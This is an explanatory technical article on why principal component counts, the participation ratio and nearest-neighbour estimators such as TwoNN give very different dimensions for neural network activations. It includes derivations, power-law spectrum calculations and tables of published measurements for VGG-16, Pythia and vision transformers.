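# Why PCA and nearest-neighbour estimates of the dimension of neural network activations differ so much

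## What PCA and nearest-neighbour estimators measure

Each layer of a neural network represents an input as a list of numbers, the activations of the layer's units. The list often has thousands of entries, but many of them rise and fall together from one input to the next, so a much smaller set of quantities may describe nearly all the variation. The size of that set is the dimension of the layer's representation. Researchers compare this dimension across layers and networks, partly because it seems related to how well a network generalises. In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) found that image classifiers with a lower dimension in their last hidden layer were more accurate on unseen images.

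Two kinds of method are commonly used to estimate the dimension of neural network activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) counts the perpendicular directions that carry most of the variance. Nearest-neighbour estimators use the distances between each point and the few points closest to it. Their results on the same activations can differ by a factor of ten or more. For the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an image-classification network, Ansuini and colleagues obtained about 200 with PCA and about 18 with nearest neighbours. The gap is the ratio between two such estimates. Explaining it requires knowing what each formula computes and when the two should give the same number.

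### From a layer to a cloud of points

A layer with D units produces D activations for each input. These activations are the coordinates of a point in D-dimensional space, so N inputs produce N points. This set of points is called the activation cloud, and D is its ambient dimension. In VGG-16, the ambient dimension is 802,816 after the first pooling layer and 4,096 in the last hidden layers.

A prompt to a language model consists of many tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own activations, so researchers must also choose which tokens' activations to use. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) followed a common practice and kept only the last token's activations, which in this kind of model depend on the whole prompt. Ten thousand prompts then give ten thousand points per layer.

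The number of inputs limits the dimension any linear method can find. Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane, and in general N points lie in a flat subspace of at most N − 1 dimensions (Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*). With 500 images, PCA can't give a dimension above 499, however many units the layer has.

### The PCA count and the participation ratio

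Arrange the activations in a matrix X with one row per input and one column per unit, and subtract from each column its mean, which moves the centre of the cloud to the origin. The covariance matrix

$$C = \frac{1}{N} X^{\top} X$$

records how strongly each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvectors are the principal components. The first points in the direction along which the cloud has the largest variance, the next in the direction of largest variance perpendicular to it, and so on. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_D$ are the variances along these directions. In this order they form the spectrum, and their sum is the total variance of the cloud.

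The PCA count is the smallest number m of components whose variances add up to a chosen share s of the total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \;\ge\; s \sum_{i=1}^{D} \lambda_i .$$

The share of variance used as the cutoff is a convention. Ansuini and colleagues used 90% and called their choice ad hoc, because the spectra decreased smoothly, with no sharp drop to mark where to stop counting components. Neuroscientists commonly use 80% for recorded neurons, according to *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021).

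The participation ratio avoids the threshold:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly m. Small eigenvalues barely change it. For example, ten eigenvalues of 1 and one of 0.01 give a participation ratio of 10.02, whereas the rank of the covariance matrix, which counts every nonzero eigenvalue, is 11. For this reason, Chun, Canatar and colleagues describe the participation ratio as a soft count that can never exceed the rank in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025).

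These measures can differ on the same data. For a spectrum of 4, 2, 1, 1, the cumulative shares of variance are 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%, so the PCA count is 3 at an 80% threshold and 4 at 90%, while the participation ratio is 64/22, or about 2.9. In practice the participation ratio is usually close to a low-threshold count. Chun and colleagues cite earlier work in which that many components typically explained 70–80% of the variance. The gap between PCA and nearest-neighbour estimates therefore tends to be smaller when the PCA estimate is a participation ratio than when it is a 90% or 99% count.

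The participation ratio also depends on sample size. Under simplifying assumptions about the lengths of the rows and columns, Chun and colleagues derived

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{observed}}} \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}},$$

where Q is the number of units sampled from a much larger population. Someone who records every unit of a layer, and wants the participation ratio of that layer alone, can drop the middle term. A true value of 500 would then come out at about 250 from 500 inputs. Too few inputs make the linear measure too low, which narrows the gap.

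### Intrinsic and linear dimension

These linear measures describe flat subspaces. The linear dimension of a cloud of points is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it, or contains nearly all its variance. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie.

A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates any point on it, but a linear dimension of 2, because it fits in a plane but not on a straight line. Bending the circle out of its plane raises its linear dimension to 3 or more and leaves its intrinsic dimension at 1. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, gives a saddle-shaped potato crisp as an example of a surface whose two dimensions differ. Two coordinates locate any point on the crisp, but the crisp occupies three dimensions of space.

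The exact intrinsic dimension d, as opposed to an estimate of it, cannot exceed the exact linear dimension L if L is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data. At any point on a smooth surface, the directions along the surface span a d-dimensional space. Since the surface lies within the flat subspace, these directions do too, so d ≤ L. The two dimensions are equal exactly when the surface is flat.

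A sufficiently twisted curve can pass through any finite set of points, so a data set by itself has no intrinsic dimension. Binnie and colleagues conclude that only the support of the underlying probability distribution has one. Estimators therefore need a property of the distribution that can be measured from a sample, usually how the probability within a distance r of a point grows with r. On a d-dimensional surface, this probability grows as $r^d$ for small r, so doubling r doubles it on a curve and quadruples it on a two-dimensional sheet. Schulte and Rügamer show that the three estimators most used on activations, TwoNN, MLE and GRIDE, all estimate this exponent, known as the pointwise dimension.

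### How TwoNN works

The exponent can be determined from the distances to two neighbours but not from one distance alone, because a short distance may only mean that the points are dense. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) builds the TwoNN estimator on the ratio of these two distances. The derivation takes four steps.

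1. Fix a point and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to its first and second nearest neighbours. Assume that out to $r_2$ the surface is practically flat and the points have a constant density ρ. The volume of a ball on the surface is proportional to the dth power of its radius r, so it can be written as $\omega_d r^d$, with a constant $\omega_d$ that equals the volume at r = 1.
2. Let $v_1 = \omega_d r_1^d$ be the volume out to the first neighbour and $v_2 = \omega_d (r_2^d - r_1^d)$ the volume of the shell between the first and the second. For points scattered at random with constant density, these are independent exponential variables with the same rate ρ.
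3. For such a pair, the probability that $v_2$ is more than t times $v_1$ is
$$\int_0^\infty \rho e^{-\rho v}\, e^{-\rho t v}\, dv = \frac{1}{1+t},$$
and the unknown density has dropped out.
4. Write $\mu = r_2/r_1$. Then $v_2/v_1 = \mu^d - 1$, so μ exceeds x exactly when $v_2/v_1$ exceeds $x^d - 1$. This has probability $x^{-d}$, and the distribution function of the ratio is
$$F(x) = 1 - x^{-d}, \qquad x \ge 1 .$$

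Given the position of the second neighbour, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The smaller ball of radius $r_2/x$ holds a share $x^{-d}$ of that volume, so the first neighbour lies inside it with probability $x^{-d}$.

Each of the N points supplies one ratio $\mu_i$. The density of the ratio is $d\,\mu^{-(d+1)}$, so the log-likelihood of the whole set is $N \log d - (d+1) \sum_i \log \mu_i$. Setting its derivative with respect to d to zero gives

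$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \log \mu_i} .$$

*Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) puts N − 1 in the numerator, which removes a small-sample bias.

Suppose that five points have ratios 1.05, 1.12, 1.25, 1.40 and 1.90. Their natural logarithms are 0.049, 0.113, 0.223, 0.336 and 0.642, which add up to 1.364. The estimate is 5/1.364 = 3.7, or 2.9 with the correction. Five points are far too few, because the standard error is over half the dimension itself by the variance formula of Denti and colleagues. With 10,000 points it falls to about 1%, if one treats the ratios as independent, so a tenfold gap in a cloud of ordinary size must have a systematic cause rather than come from random sampling error.

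Nearly half of the sum in this example comes from the single ratio of 1.90. Facco and colleagues found the same sensitivity to large ratios in their original version of the estimator, which fits a straight line through the origin to the points $(\log \mu_i, -\log(1-F(\mu_i)))$ and takes its slope as d. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed 20-dimensional distribution, the fit gave 6.05 with every point included and 22.16 after they discarded the 10% of points with the largest ratios. The same trimming barely changed the estimate for a uniform 14-dimensional cube, from 14.09 to 13.91.

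As the dimension rises, the ratios approach 1. The median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 for two dimensions, 1.035 for twenty and 1.0035 for two hundred. The method therefore relies on very small relative differences between distances to tell high dimensions apart, so a slight departure from the assumptions in step 1 can change the estimate a lot.

Levina and Bickel's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* introduced the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE), which predates TwoNN. For each point, MLE averages $\log(r_k/r_j)$ over the k − 1 neighbours nearer than the kth and inverts the result. GRIDE, from Denti and colleagues, uses the ratio of the distances to two neighbours farther away than those TwoNN uses, for instance the 64th and the 32nd, and finds d by numerical maximisation. An analyst can raise the neighbourhood scale k (the rank of the farthest neighbour used)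 and see how the estimate changes.

### Variance across the cloud, distance close by

PCA uses every pair of points. The total variance is half the average squared distance between pairs, and the variance along any direction is half the average squared difference along that direction. Squaring gives distant pairs most of the influence. The covariance matrix describes only an ellipsoid, so point clouds with quite different shapes can have the same covariance matrix. For example, a ring of radius 1 and an evenly filled disc of radius √2 both have variance 1/2 along each of two perpendicular axes, so any dimension estimate based on the covariance matrix is the same for both. With enough points, TwoNN would give values near 1 for the ring and near 2 for the disc.

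Nearest-neighbour methods use only the smallest distances, so they discard most of the information about variance. Levina and Bickel generated five-dimensional Gaussian clouds in which every pair of coordinates had the same correlation, and raised that correlation from 0 (a round cloud) towards 1 (a line). Their estimate did not drop until the correlation was very close to 1. The participation ratio drops much earlier. At a correlation of 0.5, one eigenvalue is 3 and the other four are 0.5 each, which gives a participation ratio of 2.5, half the intrinsic dimension of 5. The inequality d ≤ L still holds when L is the dimension of the flat subspace that contains the whole cloud, but a participation ratio or a 90% count can fall below d because it gives little or no weight to directions of low variance.

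A nearest-neighbour estimate can also exceed the PCA estimate because it is too high. Nearest-neighbour formulas don't include the ambient dimension, and Binnie and colleagues note that they can return values above it. TwoNN, for example, returned 22.16 in a 20-dimensional space.

The spectrum does still affect the neighbour distances. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, writes out the squared distance between two random points of a Gaussian cloud, which in terms of the spectrum is

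$$\|x_i - x_j\|^2 = 2 \sum_k \lambda_k Z_k^2 ,$$

with independent standard normal variables $Z_k$. The mean of this sum is $2\sum_k\lambda_k$ and its variance is $8\sum_k\lambda_k^2$, so the squared mean divided by the variance is exactly half the participation ratio. For a round cloud in m dimensions the same quantity is m/2. The participation ratio thus describes how widely the distances between typical pairs of a Gaussian cloud spread around their average. TwoNN depends on the extreme lower end of the same distribution, where a point's nearest neighbours are, and the mean and variance of a distribution do not fix its lower end.

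A direction affects the nearest-neighbour estimate only if the cloud's width along it is comparable to or larger than the distance between neighbours, which shrinks as points are added. Facco and colleagues spread 50,000 points over a plane and added faint Gaussian noise in 20 further directions. TwoNN gave a dimension of 2 on subsamples of about 1,000 points, but the estimate rose on larger subsamples as the distance between neighbours fell to the scale of the noise. Denti and colleagues applied TwoNN to 5,000 points from a noisy spiral in three-dimensional space and got 2.99, although a single parameter generates the spiral. A nearest-neighbour estimate therefore depends on the scale at which it is made, which is set jointly by the number of points, N, and the number of neighbours, k.

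### When the two should agree

PCA and nearest-neighbour estimates should come out close to each other when a cloud meets all of the following conditions:

- The data lie on a flat surface, so that the intrinsic and linear dimensions are equal.
- The variance is similar in every direction along that surface and negligible in every direction off it.
- The surface is a single piece, and the density of points hardly changes over the distance to the neighbours in use.
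- There are enough points for those neighbours to be close compared with the width of the surface. The number required grows exponentially with the dimension.

The uniform 14-dimensional cube comes close to this ideal, especially because Facco and colleagues joined its opposite faces when measuring distances, so no point was near an edge. Its 14 equal variances give a participation ratio of 14 and a 90% PCA count of 13, while TwoNN gives 14.09. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) applied GRIDE to 32,000 points spread evenly over cubes. In 2 and 5 dimensions, the estimate stayed almost constant at the true value while the neighbourhood size changed by several orders of magnitude.

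The two kinds of estimate can disagree even when the data are flat. *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions* used artificial recordings with true dimensions between 3 and 40, embedded linearly in 96 dimensions. A linear method recovered the true dimension every time, while the classical geometric estimators stayed near 10 whenever the true dimension was 10 or more.

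## How large the gap is in image and language models

Published measurements of the gap in trained networks range from below 1 to around 100. The networks differ, but much of the spread comes from differences in layer width, number of inputs and the linear measure used.

### Image classifiers

For VGG-16, Ansuini and colleagues (2019) reported a 90% PCA count of about 200 and a TwoNN estimate of about 18, so the PCA count is about 11 times the TwoNN estimate. Across the networks they studied, they found the PCA count to be "about one or two orders of magnitude" larger, which puts VGG-16 near the low end of that range.

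They ran PCA on the matrix of correlations between units, which is equivalent to rescaling every unit to the same variance first. This stops a few units with very large activations from dominating the count. The raw covariance matrix gave qualitatively similar results.

In many of the layers that Ansuini and colleagues studied, the PCA count cannot be 100 times the TwoNN estimate, because it cannot exceed the number of units or the number of images. For the last hidden layers of 14 classifiers, they used about 2,000 images from all the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The TwoNN estimates ranged from about 12 (for the network ResNet-152) to about 25 (for AlexNet). The narrowest of these layers have 512 units, so even a PCA count of 512 and a TwoNN estimate of 12 would give a ratio of only about 43.

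The limit on the gap is tighter in the middle of the networks, where each cloud had 500 images from a single category, such as koalas or butterflies. In the VGG and ResNet families, the TwoNN estimate peaked at 100 to 120 about a third of the way through the network, then fell towards the output. The PCA count for such a cloud is at most 499, so the gap at the peak could not have exceeded a factor of 5.

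Ansuini and colleagues do not state how many images they used to get the count of 200 for VGG-16, so a shortage of images may have lowered it. A shortage of images also lowers TwoNN estimates. They warn that TwoNN moderately underestimates dimensions above about 20, and they treat such values as lower bounds. The estimate of 18 is just below that threshold, but the peaks of 100 to 120 are far above it, so the true gap in the middle layers may be smaller than the computed one.

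### Language models

Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured both dimensions in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and seven Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The Pythia models suit the question well because they share a general design and training text and differ mainly in size, with layers from 128 to 5,120 units wide.

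For each layer, Lee and colleagues took the last token's activations in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Each sample had 10,000 points, one per text sequence, and they averaged over five samples. With that many points, only the layer's width limits the PCA count.

Most of the text came from an artificial grammar whose 17-word sentences all follow one template. The template has 12 categories of word, such as nationality, job and animal, with 50 words in each. The researchers cut the number of free choices from 12 to 6, 4 or 3, without changing how often each word appeared, by tying neighbouring words together so that the choice of one fixed the next. They repeated the measurements on 17-word passages from The Pile, Pythia's training data, which includes books, code and reference articles.

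On both kinds of text, TwoNN gave values on the order of 10 and the 99% PCA count was on the order of 1,000, about a hundredfold gap. The low TwoNN values agree with two earlier papers that Lee and colleagues cite, Cai and colleagues' *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) and Cheng and colleagues' *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (2023). Lee and colleagues' new finding was that the PCA count grows in proportion to the model's width.

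They averaged each estimate over a model's layers and fitted a straight line to the seven Pythia models' averages as a function of width. The slope is the number of dimensions added per unit of width. R is the correlation between estimate and width, and p is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if width had no effect.

| Text | Slope of 99% PCA count | R | Slope of TwoNN | R | p (TwoNN) |
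|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 12 free choices | 0.460 | 0.996 | 0.0023 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Grammar, 6 free choices | 0.427 | 0.995 | 0.0011 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Grammar, 4 free choices | 0.401 | 0.994 | 0.0009 | 0.66 | 0.11 |
| Grammar, 3 free choices | 0.357 | 0.992 | −0.0003 | −0.35 | 0.44 |
| The Pile | 0.812 | 0.999 | 0.0017 | 0.95 | 0.0009 |

On The Pile, the PCA count rises by about 812 for every 1,000 extra units of width, while the TwoNN estimate rises by 1.7, so the gap grows with model width. If the PCA count is proportional to width, this slope puts it at about 100 in the smallest Pythia model and about 4,200 in the largest. If the TwoNN estimate were, for example, 20 in both, the PCA count would be 5 times as large as the TwoNN estimate in the smallest model and 210 times as large in the largest. The ratio would be 100 in a model about 2,500 units wide.

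The TwoNN estimate changes somewhat more with model width than its near-zero slopes suggest. Over the full range of Pythia widths, the slope amounts to almost 9 dimensions for The Pile and more than 11 for the grammar with 12 free choices. Neither is small relative to an estimate in the tens. With only seven models, the slopes for the grammar do not differ significantly from zero, though the slope for The Pile does. But the same change in width adds thousands to the PCA count.

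The gap also depends on the text. Reducing the number of free choices in the grammar from 12 to 3 lowers the slope of the PCA count by 22%. In the fully trained models, it also lowers the TwoNN estimate by about 25 dimensions. This is a larger proportional drop because TwoNN estimates are only in the tens, so the gap is wider for the simpler text. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models recover the degrees of freedom underlying the text. If so, the TwoNN estimate does not fall by one dimension for each degree of freedom removed, since the grammar lost only nine free choices.

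Replacing TwoNN with MLE made almost no difference to the results. The PCA count was less robust. A few outlier dimensions pushed it below 50 in the intermediate layers of Pythia-160M when the words were in random order.

More recent work on other models supports the low nearest-neighbour values. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied six GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found intrinsic dimensions of 1–3% of the ambient dimension. No linear measure can exceed the ambient dimension, so a PCA estimate can be at most about 33 times the intrinsic dimension when that is 3% of the ambient dimension, and 100 times when it is 1%. The ratio is this large only if PCA counts every dimension of the layer.

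### Attention heads and MLPs in vision transformers

A residual stream is a sum, so one can also measure the dimension of each term. Each transformer block adds the outputs of several attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the input, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each part separately. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) compared the 99% PCA count with the TwoNN estimate for these outputs, using 80,000 ImageNet images and five vision transformers of the same size (ViT-Large, 24 blocks). CLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP learned from images paired with text, ViT from labelled images, and DINOv2 from images alone.

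For the attention heads, the two estimates are similar in the early layers. The PCA estimate then rises all the way to the output, while the TwoNN estimate rises through the first half of the network and falls towards the end, so the gap widens with depth. Over the same layers, the first principal component's share of the variance drops from around 50% to around 10%. Basile and colleagues found this pattern in all five models and on other sets of images.

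The gap for an attention head is modest because the head is small. In ViT-Large, 16 heads share a width of 1,024, so each head computes only 64 numbers. A linear map then writes them into the residual stream. Since a linear map cannot raise the linear dimension of the data, the PCA count for a head can be no more than about 64. If TwoNN gave 10, the ratio between the two estimates could not be much above 6.

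An MLP has no such bottleneck, and its gap can be much larger. In the last layer, the PCA count for the MLP was 917 in DINOv2 and 922 in ViT, which is 60 and 48 times the TwoNN estimates of 15.4 and 19.1. Both counts are about 90% of the layer's 1,024 units. Similarly, the 99% count in Pythia on The Pile grew by 0.81 for every unit of width. When the PCA count is this close to the layer's width, the gap is roughly the width divided by the TwoNN estimate.

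The measurements for the MLPs of OpenCLIP and BLIP show how the gap changes with depth. Layers are numbered from 0 to 23, and the share is the fraction of variance explained by the first principal component.

| Layer | OpenCLIP: 99% PCA count | TwoNN | Gap | Share | BLIP: 99% PCA count | TwoNN | Gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9.0 | 0.7 | 81% | 27 | 15.4 | 1.8 | 39% |
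| 4 | 67 | 17.7 | 3.8 | 43% | 53 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 25% |
| 8 | 332 | 30.5 | 10.9 | 19% | 91 | 21.4 | 4.3 | 38% |
| 12 | 445 | 27.3 | 16.3 | 12% | 159 | 24.2 | 6.6 | 18% |
| 16 | 428 | 21.0 | 20.4 | 17% | 199 | 27.1 | 7.3 | 10% |
| 19 | 478 | 16.3 | 29.4 | 4% | 41 | 18.9 | 2.2 | 80% |

In OpenCLIP, the gap widens at first because the PCA count grows much faster than TwoNN, and later mostly because TwoNN falls. From layer 0 to layer 12, the PCA count grows more than seventyfold while TwoNN triples. From layer 12 to layer 19, TwoNN falls by 40% and the PCA count rises by 7%.

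In BLIP, the gap narrows sharply between layers 16 and 19, then widens again. The PCA count drops from 199 to 41 over those layers, as one direction comes to account for 80% of the variance, while TwoNN falls much less, from 27.1 to 18.9. By the last layer, the PCA count is back up to 184 and the gap has grown to 11.5.

The gap of 0.7 in the first layer of OpenCLIP shows that even a 99% PCA count can be lower than the nearest-neighbour estimate. Three of the five models have at least one layer where this happens. One such layer is a third of the way through its network and has a PCA count of 15 and a TwoNN estimate of 17.6. In all these layers, the first principal component holds at least three quarters of the variance, so relatively few more components are needed to reach 99%.

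Basile and colleagues interpret the ratio of the two estimates as a sign of curvature, and conclude that heads in early layers are close to linear while those in later layers lie on more curved surfaces. The ratios below 1 are a reason for caution, because an exact intrinsic dimension is never above the linear one. These ratios must come from the way the two estimates work, and the same effects could also influence ratios above 1.

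### The participation ratio reverses the gap

Lee and colleagues also computed the participation ratio, a linear measure, for the Pythia models. On unshuffled sentences from the grammar, it was lower than the TwoNN estimate, so the gap, expressed as the ratio of the linear estimate to the TwoNN estimate, is less than 1. (Two of their figure captions give the opposite order, but the appendix text is explicit.)

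They called these values nonsensical, because the intrinsic dimension cannot exceed the linear dimension, and chose not to interpret them. They also offered a likely explanation: a number of components equal to the participation ratio covered only 60–80% of the variance, too little to describe the subspace that contains the data. Chun and colleagues cite a similar range, 70–80%, from earlier work, so the values seem quite ordinary for a participation ratio. The values are also mathematically possible, since a participation ratio can be lower than the intrinsic dimension.

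On the same activations, the participation ratio is below the TwoNN estimate and the 99% PCA count is far above it. The two linear measures therefore differ from each other by more than the 99% PCA count differs from TwoNN. Both are computed from the same spectrum, so nearest-neighbour estimation cannot explain the difference between them.

The same reversal must occur in some layers of the vision transformers, although Basile and colleagues did not report the participation ratio. It follows from the first component's share of the variance. If $p_i$ is the share of component i, the participation ratio can be written as

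$$PR = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} \;\le\; \frac{1}{p_1^2},$$

because the sum is at least as large as its first term. In layer 8 of OpenCLIP, the first component holds about 19% of the variance, so the participation ratio of the MLP's output is at most about 28 (29 if one allows for rounding of the share). TwoNN gives 30.5. The 99% PCA count for this layer is 332, which makes a gap of 10.9, yet the participation ratio would put the gap below 1.

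The bound is even lower where a single direction dominates. In layer 19 of BLIP, one direction accounts for 80% of the variance, which limits the participation ratio to about 1.6, while the TwoNN estimate is 18.9. In the later layers of OpenCLIP, the bound is too loose to show whether the participation ratio is below the TwoNN estimate. In layer 12, for example, the leading direction accounts for only 12% of the variance, so the participation ratio could be as high as 69, while the TwoNN estimate is 27.3.

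The table below brings the measurements together. N is the number of inputs and D the ambient dimension.

| Model and layer | N | D | Linear measure | TwoNN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, last hidden layer | not stated | 4,096 | 90% PCA count: about 200 | about 18 | 11 |
| Pythia, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, residual stream | 10,000 | 128–5,120 | 99% PCA count: order of 1,000 | order of 10 | order of 100 |
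| Pythia, residual stream, unshuffled grammar | 10,000 | 128–5,120 | Participation ratio: below TwoNN | order of 10 | below 1 |
| Five ViT-Large models, attention heads | 80,000 | 64 per head | 99% PCA count: rises with depth | rises, then falls | near 1 in early layers, then rising |
| DINOv2, last MLP | 80,000 | 1,024 | 99% PCA count: 917 | 15.4 | 60 |
| ViT, last MLP | 80,000 | 1,024 | 99% PCA count: 922 | 19.1 | 48 |
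| BLIP, last MLP | 80,000 | at most 1,024 | 99% PCA count: 184 | 16.0 | 11.5 |
| OpenCLIP, first MLP | 80,000 | at most 1,024 | 99% PCA count: 6 | 9.0 | 0.7 |

The TwoNN estimates for individual layers in this table all lie between 9 and about 19, while the linear measures range from 6 to over 900, so most of the variation in the gap comes from the linear measures. Some of that variation reflects real differences between networks, but the threshold alone can change the figure considerably. For instance, the gaps of 48 for ViT and 11 for VGG-16 are not evidence that the transformer's activations have a more complicated shape, because one uses a 99% PCA count and the other a 90% count. For Pythia, the gap is above or below 1 depending on which linear measure is used.

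## Slowly decaying spectra and the PCA count

When the eigenvalues fall slowly, with no sudden drop between large and negligible variances, a participation ratio and a 99% PCA count can differ as widely as they did in the Pythia models. The "linear dimension" of such a cloud depends mostly on the threshold.

### Adding up a power-law spectrum

A simple model of a slowly decaying spectrum is a power law, $\lambda_k = k^{-\alpha}$, where k is the component's rank and the exponent α sets how fast the variances fall. The formula needs no scale factor because multiplying every eigenvalue by the same constant changes none of the linear measures.

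Take α = 1 and a layer of 4,096 units. The second component has half the variance of the first, the hundredth has a hundredth of it, and the last has 1/4,096. The sums are

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4096} \frac{1}{k} \approx \ln 4096 + 0.577 = 8.895, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{4096} \frac{1}{k^2} \approx 1.645,$$

so the participation ratio is 8.895²/1.645, or about 48.

The first m variances add up to about ln m + 0.577. PCA therefore needs 1,683 components to reach 90% of the total variance (a sum of 8.006) and 3,748 to reach 99% (a sum of 8.806). The table shows how the variance is distributed across components.

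| Ranks | Components | Sum of variances | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–48 | 48 | 4.459 | 50.1% |
| 49–1,683 | 1,635 | 3.547 | 39.9% |
| 1,684–3,748 | 2,065 | 0.800 | 9.0% |
| 3,749–4,096 | 348 | 0.089 | 1.0% |

The third row contains 2,065 components, more than half of the 99% count, and each holds between 0.003% and 0.007% of the variance. The 99% count is 78 times the participation ratio. This difference is about as large as the hundredfold gap in language models, even though neither number is a nearest-neighbour estimate.

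With α = 1.5 the variances fall faster. They add up to 2.581 and their squares to 1.202, which gives a participation ratio of 5.5. The first 48 components now hold 90% of the variance, but the next 9% takes another 1,181. The same sums for four exponents, all with 4,096 units, are:

| Exponent α | Share of first component | Participation ratio | 50% count | 90% count | 99% count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
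| 0.8 | 4.6% | 212 | 278 | 2,654 | 3,929 |
| 1.0 | 11.2% | 48 | 48 | 1,683 | 3,748 |
| 1.2 | 21.5% | 16 | 8 | 557 | 3,225 |
| 1.5 | 38.7% | 5.5 | 2 | 48 | 1,229 |

The participation ratio falls by a factor of 38 from the first row to the last, while the 99% count falls by a factor of only 3. The participation ratio depends mainly on the first few eigenvalues, whereas the 99% count depends on the thousands of small ones.

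The exponent α also determines how the PCA count changes with layer width. When α is below 1, the total variance keeps growing with width, and the count at any fixed threshold tends towards a fixed fraction of the units. For α = 0.8 and a 99% threshold, that fraction is 95%. When α is above 1, the total variance converges, so the count eventually levels off, though the layer may have to be very wide first. For α = 1.5, the 90% count levels off at 59 and the 99% count at 5,861, which exceeds the width of the largest Pythia model.

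### Spectra of trained networks

The smoothly falling spectra that Ansuini and colleagues found in image classifiers don't seem to be a product of training. They found that the 90% count varied across the layers of VGG-16 in qualitatively the same way with random weights as after training. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) suggests why. In its model, data with a power-law covariance pass through a random linear projection and then a nonlinearity, and the output has exactly the same exponent as the input. Natural images already have a power-law covariance, so a network can have a slowly decaying spectrum before training.

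Recent measurements in language models put the exponent fairly close to 1. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) trained LLaMA-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters and reported typical exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3 for activations inside the feed-forward blocks (the MLPs). Their participation ratios are consistent with the lower end of this range. A pure power law with α = 1.1 over 3,072 units has a participation ratio of 25, and at that width they measured 25 in the 130-million-parameter model and 29 in the 250-million one.

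They also varied the width of these blocks. In the 130-million-parameter model, an eightfold increase in width raised the participation ratio from 14 to 53. It raised a measure based on the entropy of the spectrum, which gives small eigenvalues more weight, from 135 to 1,257. The extra units mostly added low-variance directions, which raise a PCA count when the variance threshold is high.

Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, measured the exponent in language models with up to 3.57 billion parameters. They fitted it only over a window of ranks, which was 100–200 for the smallest models and 400–800 for the largest. Early in training, the exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 1.0. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fitted power laws layer by layer and found that the exponent rises with depth and falls during training. After training it was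 often below 1, although the paper also mentions measured values of 1.2 to 1.3.

These figures are not directly comparable, because the layers, fitting windows and stages of training differ. A model's architecture and performance do not determine the exponent either. Liu and colleagues trained the same architecture with different batch sizes (the amount of text per update) and found systematically different spectra when the runs had reached equal loss. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, followed OLMo-2 and Pythia models through training. The spectrum first collapsed onto a few directions, then spread out until its entropy-based dimension had grown two- to threefold, and later contracted again.

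Describing a spectrum with a single exponent is also a simplification. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) fitted five types of curve to the spectra of a different matrix, the model's information metric. A single power law was the preferred fit in under 7% of cases, and the slope changed at some point in every spectrum. If activation spectra bend in the same way, an exponent fitted over ranks 100 to 200 would poorly predict both the participation ratio, which depends on earlier ranks, and the 99% count, which depends on later ones.

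Even so, exponents in this range are enough to explain why the PCA counts that Lee and colleagues measured grow almost in proportion to width. Over the widths of their Pythia models, 128 to 5,120, the 99% count grows by about 0.91 per extra unit of width if the spectrum is a pure power law with α = 1, and by about 0.77 if α = 1.2. They measured a slope of 0.812 on The Pile, which corresponds to an exponent a little under 1.2, and slopes of 0.36 to 0.46 on the artificial grammar, which correspond to exponents between 1.2 and 1.5.

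*Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that 563 components were needed to explain 90% of the variance in 768-dimensional features from DINOv2-B, a vision model. The paper doesn't give an exponent, but a pure power law would need one of about 0.7 to produce this count. The features had been normalised, which probably evened out their variances, so the raw activations might have a steeper spectrum. A shortage of data cannot explain the count, because the covariance was computed from 25.6 million image patches.

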